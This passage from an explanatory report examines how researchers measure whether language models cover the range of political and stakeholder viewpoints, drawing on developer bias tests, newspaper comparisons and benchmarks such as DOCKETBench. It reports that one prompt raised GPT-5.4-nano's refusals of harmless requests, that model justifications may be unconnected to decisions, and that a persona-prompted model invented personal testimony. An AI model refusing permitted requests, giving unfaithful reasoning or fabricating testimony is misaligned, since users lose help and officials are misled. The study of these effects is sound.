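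Across models, however, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The models that readers found more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41 between slant score and coverage. A slant score of zero means neutral, and a negative score means a lean towards the Democrats. All seven models in the comparison scored below zero, so a higher score means a more neutral model.

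The evidence for this is thin. With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Two other measures that use only the models' rank order gave weaker correlations of −0.32 and −0.24. o4-mini may also account for much of the pattern, since it had the widest coverage on these questions and ranked second for slant in the original study.

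The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a low slant score is not evidence of wide coverage. When Hall and his colleagues prompted models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Those answers also used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, but an answer can use such words without including another viewpoint.

### Viewpoints that nobody holds

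If coverage were the only target, a chatbot could improve its score by listing every position it could think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second quantity, validity. Let $O_H$ be the set of viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible, and $O_M$ the set that the answer presents:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

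Coverage is defined as before, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that people support. The same viewpoint can be worded differently, so someone has to match the answer's viewpoints to people's viewpoints by meaning.

Suppose a town's residents hold four viewpoints on the plaza. An answer that presents three of them and no others has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. An answer that presents all four, plus four that no resident holds, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. The second answer would rank higher on coverage alone, even though it would give a council member a false picture of local opinion.

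OvertonBench gives no credit for invented viewpoints, because no rater holds them. But it doesn't penalize them either, unless the padding irritates the raters. The risk of rewarding padding is greater when a language model counts the viewpoints, because *PERSPECTRA* found that models tend to count too many. Such a model might credit an answer twice for making the same point in different words.

A validity test is only as good as its list of real viewpoints. If 1 percent of the public holds a view, a random panel of 60 people has a 55 percent chance of including nobody who holds it ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$). If the panel misses the view, the test would wrongly class it as invented. For the plaza, the missing view might be that of people who can't shop downtown without parking at the door. A better list would need a larger sample or a deliberate search for the groups most likely to be missing.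 Wu and Bodhwani suggest drawing up separate lists for different groups, and found no existing work that had done so for Overton pluralism. They cite OvertonBench and PLURALEVAL, a benchmark that uses online discussions, as examples of lists that came from people.

### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political tests of their own models in late 2025. Each test includes a measure of one-sidedness, but neither estimates what share of the public's viewpoints an answer covers.

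OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. Asymmetric coverage, which means omitting legitimate perspectives, was one of the three most common forms of bias, along with presenting political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant.

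The overall scores were low. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for OpenAI o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. Readers can't work out from these scores how many viewpoints an answer covers, because each score combines five faults and the grader looks for signs of bias without a list of the views people hold. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

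OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, almost a tenth of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be under 0.01 percent.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 Maverick in 66.

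A high score here is little evidence of what any one reader sees. A model would score as perfectly even-handed if it wrote a wholly one-sided essay for stricter gun laws and an equally good one against them, even though each user would get only one of the essays.

The test's second measure comes closer to measuring coverage, as it is the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views, either by presenting them or by adding caveats. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35, Grok 4 in 34 and Llama 4 Maverick in 31. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often. (Anthropic first published 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later.) A low percentage is not necessarily a fault, because many prompts asked for a persuasive essay or an argument for one position. A single "however" could also be enough for an answer to count, even if it said nothing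 more about the other side.

In the test, the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, which tell Claude to be balanced on political questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably affect the results.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, who worked on Model Slant, objects to both companies' use of their own models as graders. He argues that a model may not detect its own political lean, and his team's research found that models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic did check its grader against others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92 percent of the pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*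 adds that when the two models disagreed, Claude sometimes gave lower scores to pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one got a better argument. These results make it less likely that Claude was lenient towards its own answers, but they don't answer Hall's objection, because two models can agree with each other and still differ from the public.

### A newspaper's test of newer models

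In mid-2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Arya, which the social media platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in half of its answers. Claude presented both sides in 57 percent of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

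The developers' reports sound more reassuring than these results, although the numbers don't contradict each other. OpenAI's figure of 0.01 percent covers everything people ask ChatGPT, and it predates GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, but a model can improve in this way and still give only one side in more than four answers out of ten.

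Gemini's result also seems to conflict with OvertonBench, where the judge gave Gemini 3 Pro the lowest coverage of any model. The tests used different versions of Gemini and the judge is unreliable, either of which could explain the difference, but both results could also be right. OvertonBench found nearly ten viewpoints on the average political question. An answer that represented one group on the left and one on the right would pass the Post's test but score only about 0.2 on OvertonBench, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 0.188.

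Counting sides also gives an answer credit for including any opposing argument, even one that few people accept. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument in favor, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model that leaves them out is not necessarily biased. A survey could measure how many Americans favor conquest, but people would still disagree about whether a fair answer has to include an argument for it.

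## Which affected people the answer names

An answer can give the left's and the right's arguments about a policy and still leave out the people it would affect. Cooper and Velásquez tested for that omission in June 2026 with 100 dilemmas and four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode. All except Sonnet are budget models.

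### One hundred everyday dilemmas

The dilemmas come from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), a public test set of 1,360 dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote each one as a short situation that ends in a choice between two actions. In one, a dinner guest has to decide whether to eat a dish they dislike because a friend took trouble over it. In another, someone could stay late at work for a promotion but has promised to help with childcare. GPT-4 also listed the parties to each dilemma and the values at stake for them. To check realism, the researchers compared 90 of the dilemmas with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behavior, and found about half similar to the matching post.

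Cooper and Velásquez told each model to think step by step and then answer. A second model, the judge, counted the affected parties and the stated doubts in each output. An output counted as stakeholder collapse if it mentioned at most one affected party, and as uncertainty suppression if it stated no doubts. Depending on the model, collapse occurred in 15 to 31 percent of outputs and suppression in 50 to 72 percent. The judge saw only the output, not GPT-4's list of parties, so these rates don't measure how many relevant people the outputs left out.

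Few people tell a chatbot to think step by step, but leaving out that instruction doesn't seem to make its answers name more of the affected parties. On 30 of the dilemmas, with Grok and Sonnet answering, one judge counted an average of 2.7 parties per output without the instruction and 3.1 with it.

The rates for GPT-5.4-nano are less reliable than the others. In the main results, a new prompt lowered its collapse rate by 30 percentage points and its suppression rate by 72. But the starting rates given in an appendix are 14.6 and 50 percent, too low to fall that far. One day after the main run, the same model with the same step-by-step prompt showed neither fault on a smaller set of dilemmas. Cooper and Velásquez think the most likely explanation is an update to the hosted model between the two runs.

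### A prompt in five parts

The new prompt, which Cooper and Velásquez call narration-of-thought, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It asks for five sections in the first person:

1. Protagonist: who is deciding, in what role, and what they know.
2. Stakeholders: whose lives the decision touches, and what each has at stake.
3. Consequences: what each action would lead to for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead.
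4. Uncertainty: what remains unknown about each of those futures.
5. Commitment: a decision, and why it is better than the alternatives.

With this prompt, collapse fell to 1.2 percent or less on every model. Suppression fell to about 1 percent on GPT-5.4-nano, but the two Claude models still stated no doubts in 20 to 25 percent of outputs, even though the prompt asked for doubts.

In the dilemma about the project manager's sick colleague, the number of affected parties named rose from one to six. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.4-nano treated the illness as a hard constraint on the project and then considered what compromising on quality would mean. Under the five-part prompt, it wrote as the manager, called the colleague Maya, and began with her stake, which was recovery. It also listed the rest of the team, who risked burnout; a sponsor among the company's leaders, who risked business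 credibility; customers waiting for the work; and compliance. The model described its projections as scenarios, not predictions, so neither label applied.

The manager counts as one of the six parties, and the prompt's first instruction requires the model to describe the manager, so any output that follows the prompt names at least one. The model may be guessing at some of the others. A real manager with this problem might have no executive sponsor, and could waste time on an imagined sponsor's concerns.

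### More people or only more words

Cooper and Velásquez report that the five-part outputs were five to seven times as long as the step-by-step ones, although Grok's were only about one and a half times as long. Longer text has more room to mention people, so the five-part prompt might work only by making models write more.

To test this, the researchers wrote a comparison prompt and allowed it a similar length. It told the model to think in detail, explore every relevant perspective and state its uncertainty before committing. That was enough to cut collapse to between 0 and 3 percent and suppression to between 0 and 14 percent. To see whether the five-part prompt still added anything, Cooper and Velásquez compared the counts themselves, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

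$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ is the count in a randomly chosen output under the five-part prompt, and $Y$ is the same count under the other prompt. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that the five-part output always has the higher count. At 0.90, the five-part output has the higher count in about 95 percent of pairs, if ties count as half.

They also reanalyzed the original comparison with the step-by-step prompt. They estimated how each count rises with output length, subtracted that effect and compared what remained.

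| Model | Parties, against the detailed prompt | Doubts, against the detailed prompt | Parties, against step-by-step, length-adjusted | Doubts, against step-by-step, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | +0.90 | +0.93 | +0.51 | +0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.14 | −0.44 | +0.33 | +0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.79 | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.88 | +0.65 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

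The five-part prompt produced clearly more parties than the detailed prompt on three models and clearly more doubts on two. Grok is the exception, perhaps because its outputs were longer under the detailed prompt. After the adjustment for length, the advantage remains on the OpenAI and xAI models and nearly disappears on the Claude models. Cooper and Velásquez infer that the Claude models already named as many parties for the length of their answers, and that the five-part prompt only made them write more.

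The adjustment for length is hard to interpret because, when one prompt produces nearly all the long outputs, no calculation can cleanly separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of length. A short answer may also name a reasonable number of people per hundred words, but that matters little to someone it leaves out.

Models may name more affected people and doubts simply because the prompt asks for them. This explanation fits Cooper and Velásquez's results at least as well as their own, which credits the prompt's narrative form. They removed the five sections of their prompt one at a time and tested each shortened version on Sonnet. Answers named fewer parties without the stakeholder section (δ = −0.41) and far fewer doubts without the uncertainty section (δ = −0.92). Removing the protagonist, the most story-like part, made little difference. The detailed prompt doesn't ask for a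 story, yet suppression under it was 0 percent on Haiku and 4 percent on Sonnet, far below the rates under the five-part prompt. Those two figures are less certain because they come from only one output per dilemma.

An answer can name more affected people without getting longer. Cooper and Velásquez had a model repeatedly revise the prompt based on a judge's scores. The best version asks for at least six parties, with one sharp sentence on what each has at stake. It produced shorter outputs than the original prompt on all four models and raised the average number of parties on three of them, including from 5.0 to 7.8 on Grok. The increase is partly due to the models following the instruction to name at least six.

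As a side effect, the original five-part prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones to 23.6 percent, from 13.6 percent with the step-by-step prompt. The other three models' refusal rates did not change significantly.

### Who does the counting

Language models made every count in the study, and no human rated the outputs. The main judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second was GPT-5.4-nano, and the study also tested both models. The judges counted the same number of parties in 56 percent of outputs and the same number of doubts in 41 percent. Most disagreements were small. Agreement was 0.72 for parties and 0.57 for doubts on a measure that penalizes large gaps most heavily, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

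Small disagreements between judges still matter for uncertainty suppression, because the label depends on whether a judge counts no doubts or one. The 50 to 72 percent range is therefore less certain than it looks. The direction of the effect is more certain, because Grok, as a third judge on 30 dilemmas, ranked the prompts in the same order for parties and for doubts.

### Considerations that models know but leave out

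A model may leave people out because it can't identify them, or because nothing in the request led it to mention them. *MoReBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, offers some evidence on which reason is more common. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for its 1,000 dilemmas, some from DailyDilemmas. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about that case, and a model judges which ones an output meets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, lost credit on a dilemma about AI in mental health care because its reasoning never mentioned the patients.

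In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. These checklists captured 84 to 89 percent of what the experts had listed, weighted by importance. When the same models answered the dilemmas, their answers scored 68 to 72 percent against the experts' lists. The models could therefore produce much of what their answers left out when asked for it, which fits the effect of the five-part prompt.

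The checklist scores may be generous. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 81 percent, nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. The judge may instead be counting a broadly worded criterion as a match for an expert's more specific one.

The lists also differ in what they leave out. Zhu and Lazar compared them on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts' lists seemed to contain the most unmatched points. Summed over 11 models, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in an expert's. The models' extra points were mostly about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, while the experts' more often concerned effects on other people. Effects on institutions or the public appeared 198 times among the experts' extra points and 135 times among the models', and effects on relationships or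 trust appeared 75 and 57 times, respectively. In one dilemma, an AI system could leave technical hints that would help developers build more powerful successors. The expert's list included whether the answer identified the wider public who might be harmed, and the list from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had no equivalent.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44 percent of the experts' criteria were too narrow, because a good answer could reasonably omit what they required. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 percent. But making a criterion more general can remove an affected person from it. Under one original criterion, the answer had to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist without a clear way forward. The rewritten version covers treatment options and future care, so an answer can meet it without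 mentioning the therapist.

### Naming a party and weighing its interests

Cooper and Velásquez count the parties that an answer names, but they don't measure whether those parties' interests affect the verdict. *MoReBench* scores identifying the relevant considerations separately from integrating them, which includes making reasonable trade-offs when they conflict. All 14 models tested, which date from 2025, met a smaller share of the integrating criteria than of the identifying criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 met 53 percent of the identifying criteria and 43 percent of the integrating criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32 and 27 percent. The integrating criteria may simply be harder, but the result gives no reason to assume that a model that names a party will also weigh that party's interests well.

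Even a passage that appears to weigh interests may not have influenced the decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the concern that a model's moral justifications can be fluent but causally unconnected to its output. A tester could look for a connection by changing one party's stake, such as by raising the number of disabled visitors in the plaza question from a handful to several hundred a week, and checking whether the decision ever changes. Cooper and Velásquez do report that the five-part prompt led models to name more people and to vary less in their decisions on a given dilemma.

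### Agreement among simulated parties

Cooper and Velásquez also tried a debate version, in which copies of one model play the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party. The copies state their positions, reply to one another and restate their views. A model acting as moderator writes a compromise, collects the changes each party requests and combines them in a final proposal, which each party must accept or reject.

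When the parties only debated and had to choose from a fixed list of actions, 6 percent of debates ended in full agreement. With the moderator and the final vote, 95 percent did, counting only the 82 of 100 debates that reached that vote. The form of the ballot accounts for some of the increase. One round earlier, the parties could still accept a compromise on condition of changes. No party rejected it outright, but no debate reached full agreement, because each party wanted a different change. The final vote removed the option of conditional acceptance, although the moderator had by then addressed nearly all the requests.

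High agreement doesn't show that the parties were well represented. In a later comparison on 30 dilemmas, parties reached full agreement in 63 percent of debates when they used the plain step-by-step prompt and 52 percent when they used the five-part prompt. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement in such a procedure is not the consent of real stakeholders.

Comparisons with real groups support the warning. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with a DeepSeek model, starting each simulated member from a real participant's first answer. For the 45 groups in which every human spoke, 51 percent of the human groups fully agreed by the end, compared with 85 percent of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode. Shao then reworded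 the puzzle so the model couldn't rely on the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, nearly all the groups still agreed, and 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Most policy disputes, unlike logic puzzles, have no correct answer. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, play Korean citizens discussing subjects such as environmental policy. With GPT-6-sol, between 35 and 50 percent of the simulated citizens changed their position. The researchers then repeated the discussions with each citizen seeing only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups' average final positions were nearly the same as in the original discussions. A simulated merchant who accepts the moderator's plan for the plaza might likewise have accepted it regardless of what the others wrote.

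One model usually represents all the affected people, which is part of the problem. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of models start with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found less "artificial consensus" when a different model argued for each value.

Jang and colleagues suggest using such discussions to bring out arguments and perspectives, not to replace a real public. A simulated wheelchair user might remind the council to ask about drop-off points, but the council could not learn from its vote for the plaza what the town's wheelchair users think.

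## Whose side models take in disputes over regulation

When a US federal agency proposes a new rule, stakeholders can object in writing, and the agency keeps their comments on record. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected ten years of these comments and tested whether models could reproduce the claims made by businesses, unions, campaign groups and private citizens.

### What public comments record

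The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule, let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what they send, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Some rules are exempt, such as those on military matters.

According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), anyone may comment on any part of a proposed rule, usually within 30 to 60 days. The agency must base its decision on the evidence and arguments in the record and respond to major criticisms, so it can't adopt a rule just because more commenters supported it than opposed it. Levin notes in a Yale Law Journal Forum essay that the Supreme Court now treats answering significant comments as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act.

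Commenters therefore have a reason to be specific. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter argued that, because of the cost and the limits of airlines' technology, airlines should only have to tell passengers when a wheelchair was not on the aircraft. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether the wheelchair is on board, and whether it was too large or heavy for the flight. Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 comments on provisions that an agency had changed or added, and GPT-5-mini classified about 14 percent of them as comments whose wording the agency had adopted.

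The record still leaves people out. AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) describes a 2021 proposal on refunds for late baggage that drew about 29 comments. Airlines sent 14 of them, consumer groups four and ticket agents two. Travelers whose bags arrive late may never hear that the government wants comments. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, observe that well-resourced organizations with specialized knowledge have long dominated the process.

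The groups that comment on regulations raise different concerns. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63 percent of industry comments were mainly about costs and other economic effects, and 67 percent of law firms' comments were about legal authority. Advocacy groups wrote most often about the environment, and unions about safety. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that such tools could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. If a tool favored some groups' concerns, officials who relied on it might not notice.

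### Comparing model claims with human claims

Spangher and colleagues' dataset contains 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. Their test, DOCKETBench, uses 558 rulemakings in which the proposal had 5 to 100 provisions and drew at least three relevant claims. A claim is a short statement that makes one point about a provision. Software first merged near-identical form letters so that a mass campaign would count once, and a language model then split the comments into claims. This left 43,371 distinct human claims.

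The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-8B, all from 2024 or 2025. In the prompt behind the main results, they list a proposed rule's provisions and ask the model what comments members of the public are likely to submit, although they describe the task as asking how the rule should change. They tell the model to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, but don't mention unions. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts public comments, not what it would recommend.

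For each model claim, software finds the three most similar human claims about the same rulemaking. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each pair makes the same point, related points, different points or opposing points. Three measures follow from these labels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{model claims that make the same point as a human claim}}{\text{all model claims}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{human claims that a model claim repeats}}{\text{all human claims}}$$

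$$\text{agreement}(g) = \frac{\text{same}_g}{\text{same}_g + \text{opposing}_g}$$

Precision is similar to validity and recall is similar to viewpoint coverage, but precision and recall count specific claims instead of broad viewpoints. Agreement covers only pairs in which the human claim came from group $g$ and the judge chose "same" or "opposing".

Suppose a model makes 10 claims about the wheelchair rule and people make 16. One model claim makes the same point as three airline claims, and another makes the same point as one union claim. Precision is 2/10, or 20 percent, and recall is 4/16, or 25 percent. A third model claim opposes one airline claim, and a fourth opposes two union claims. Agreement is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 with airlines and 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 with unions. The model's other six claims do not affect agreement.

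### Few matches and little opposition

Without special prompting, precision ranged from 18 percent for GPT-5 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3-70B, and recall from 27 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 40 percent for GPT-5-mini. Most of the unmatched claims made a different point about a subject that people had raised. Depending on the model, 12 to 17 percent of its claims were too different from every human claim for the software to pair them.

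Low precision is not necessarily a fault, because a point nobody else made may be good. In *New York Times* debates, *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that 65 percent of human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3 percent of models'. A new human commenter might therefore also score well below 100 percent for precision on DOCKETBench, but Spangher and colleagues give no human figure. Models matched human arguments much more often in the newspaper debates, where 77 percent of their main arguments overlapped substantially with a human one. A broad argument is probably easier to match than a claim about one provision of a technical rule.

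Models came closer to imitating the style of human comments than their substance. Between 65 and 80 percent of the style features in the models' full-length comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in human comments on the same rule. This similarity makes the missing substance harder to notice. In an experiment by Arsenault and Kreps, reviewers gave higher ratings to mock comments that people had written with a model's help, regardless of the writer's education. The writers found the task easier but did not report understanding the policy any better.

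Spangher and colleagues also classified each claim by its request to the agency and its type of argument. The table compares GPT-5-mini's claims with the human ones on six of these categories, leaving out technical, legal and economic arguments, among others.

| Type of claim | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
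| Supports the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5-mini rarely supported a proposal outright either. It mostly suggested improvements, on the assumption that there would be a rule. This differs from a lean towards existing policy, because the proposals would change existing policy. *Argument Collapse* found a smaller difference in the same direction, with models opposing the proposition in 34.5 percent of essays and people in 43.1 percent. Part of GPT-5-mini's result may come from the prompt, which asked for concrete points about particular requirements and thresholds and so invited amendments more than objections to the whole rule.

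Losing arguments from values matters most for contested questions. A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or that the agency has given too few details about implementation, and people who disagree about whether a rule is fair could all accept that claim. One real commenter objected that proposed fee increases would target low-income people of color and leave immigrant communities without protection from deportation, and clearer wording would not answer that objection.

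### Which groups the models agreed with

The next table shows each model's agreement with six groups. It groups law firms with the clients they represent. The government group consists of public bodies that submit comments, such as state or local agencies, so agreement with it is not the same as support for the proposal.

| | Individuals | Industry | Advocacy | Government | Experts | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
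| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Human commenters | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, and four agreed least with unions. The low figures for unions are more certain than the high ones for government. For GPT-4o-mini, the 95 percent confidence interval for unions (0.30 to 0.46) is well below the interval for industry (0.56 to 0.61), but the interval for government (0.57 to 0.78) overlaps industry's. GPT-5 agreed with unions about as often as with advocacy groups.

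The table covers only the 21 to 30 percent of the models' claims that received a "same" or "opposing" label, so agreement of 0.68 does not mean that a model reproduced 68 percent of a group's claims.

The models repeated unions' claims about as often as chance would predict, but they contradicted them more often than they contradicted other groups' claims. Spangher and colleagues compared each group's share of the matched human claims with the share it would have if matches fell at random among the people who commented on that rule. Across ten runs, every group was within about 4 percent of its expected share. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models rarely make the points that unions, advocates and individuals make.

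Across the five models, agreement was 0.44 with unions and 0.54 with other groups. The subject of the claims explains about half of this difference. Three quarters of the union claims in the test were about safety, compared with 14 percent of other groups' claims, and the models agreed less with safety claims than with procedural or economic ones. When the researchers gave the union claims the same mix of subjects as the others, agreement with unions rose to 0.49.

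It is doubtful that models contradict unions more than people do. Spangher and colleagues write in the main text that human commenters also agree with unions least, but that models agree with them even less. In their short results table, however, human commenters agree least with advocacy groups. Their full table gives no human figure for unions because the sample contained only six relevant pairs. People agreed with the unions in four of those six (67 percent).

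A larger comparison checked human claims from other rulemakings at the same agency against the claims in the test. The claims from other rulemakings agreed with union claims 14 percent of the time and with other groups' claims 23 to 36 percent of the time. In an appendix, Spangher and colleagues conclude that models are not more opposed to unions than other commenters are. This contradicts their main text but fits their evidence better. A model that follows majority opinion among commenters can still leave out a minority's demands, but that is a different fault from a specific bias against unions.

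### When a model argues both sides

Some of the disagreement comes from models making opposing points about the same provision. For example, a model's list of likely comments on pilots' working hours might include both a demand for longer rest periods and a complaint that they would cost too much. Of the human claims that a model either repeated or contradicted, it did both for 18 percent. For union claims, the figure was 33 percent.

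Low agreement alone is not evidence that a model's list was one-sided. The prompt asked for comments that various people would submit, so a list with both points is better than a list with one. But if each point counted once, the agreement measure would give the list with both points only 0.5. A list with full Overton pluralism could therefore score well below the average of 0.75 for human commenters, each of whom usually argues for one side.

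Better evidence comes from the 32 percent of cases in which a model contradicted a human claim without ever making that claim itself. In the remaining 50 percent, the model only repeated the claim. Spangher and colleagues also recalculated agreement, counting each human claim once, by its most common label. Overall agreement rose only from 0.53 to 0.59, so arguing both sides explains part of the gap between models and people, but not most of it.

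The "opposing" label is also unreliable. The researchers gave 1,987 pairs to four other models, which confirmed GPT-4o-mini's "opposing" labels only 18 to 33 percent of the time and usually chose "related" instead. If those pairs are only related, many of the agreement figures are too low. When two judges each chose either "same" or "opposing", they agreed in 71 to 84 percent of cases. A person who labeled 52 pairs without seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed with it on 87 percent of them. Two more judges also found the lowest agreement with unions, but they ranked the five models differently. The table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 agrees with people more than Llama 3.3-70B does.

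### Asking a model to write as a union

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person or group would. Spangher and colleagues wrote seven of these prompts, one each for a company, a union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a state or local government, a law firm and a private citizen. The union prompt told the model to focus on worker safety, job protection, fair labor standards and the economic effects on workers. For every rule, each model wrote one set of claims per persona, and the researchers pooled the seven sets.

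Recall rose from 38 to 60 percent on GPT-5 and from 27 to 54 percent on GPT-4o-mini, while precision rose by no more than about two percentage points on any model. Most of the gain in recall came from writing more claims, which gave more chances for a match. GPT-5 wrote 92,485 claims with the personas and 29,183 without them. Llama 3.3-70B, however, wrote about half as many claims with the personas as without them, and its recall still rose from 33 to 46 percent. Asking for several perspectives seems to have helped at least that model in some way besides adding text.

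Models given the persona of a group, such as a union, did not reliably reproduce what that group had said. A persona that worked well would mostly match claims from its own group. The personas matched those claims only 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and matched other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often.

Personas changed which side a model took, though not always in the expected direction. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76 percent of the time when it wrote as a government body, but only 51 percent when it wrote as a private citizen. With all seven personas pooled, agreement with unions changed by five percentage points or less on the OpenAI models, rose from 26 to 44 percent on Llama 3.3-70B, and fell from 46 to 36 percent on Llama 3.1-8B. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) raises the concern that persona prompts in general miss the variety of opinion within a group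 and may change only surface features of the answer.

A persona can also lead a model to invent personal experience. When GPT-5-mini wrote as a private citizen about renewable fuel standards, it described friends and cousins who took second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut its shifts. This fictional story resembles the testimony that was missing from the model's other claims, and an official who mistook it for a real comment would have false evidence about conditions in a real town.

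Spangher and colleagues suggest that the models lacked information more than instructions. When they gave GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules, its precision rose from 18 to 25 percent, more than any persona prompt achieved. But its recall fell from 38 to 29 percent, so the facts may have made its claims more realistic while narrowing their range. They also acknowledge that their personas were simple, with one short description and one attempt each. Examples of real union comments, or several rounds of questions, might produce better results. Their test shows that a basic persona prompt is a poor way to achieve steerable pluralism in this setting, but it doesn't show that models are incapable of it.

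### From public comments to advice

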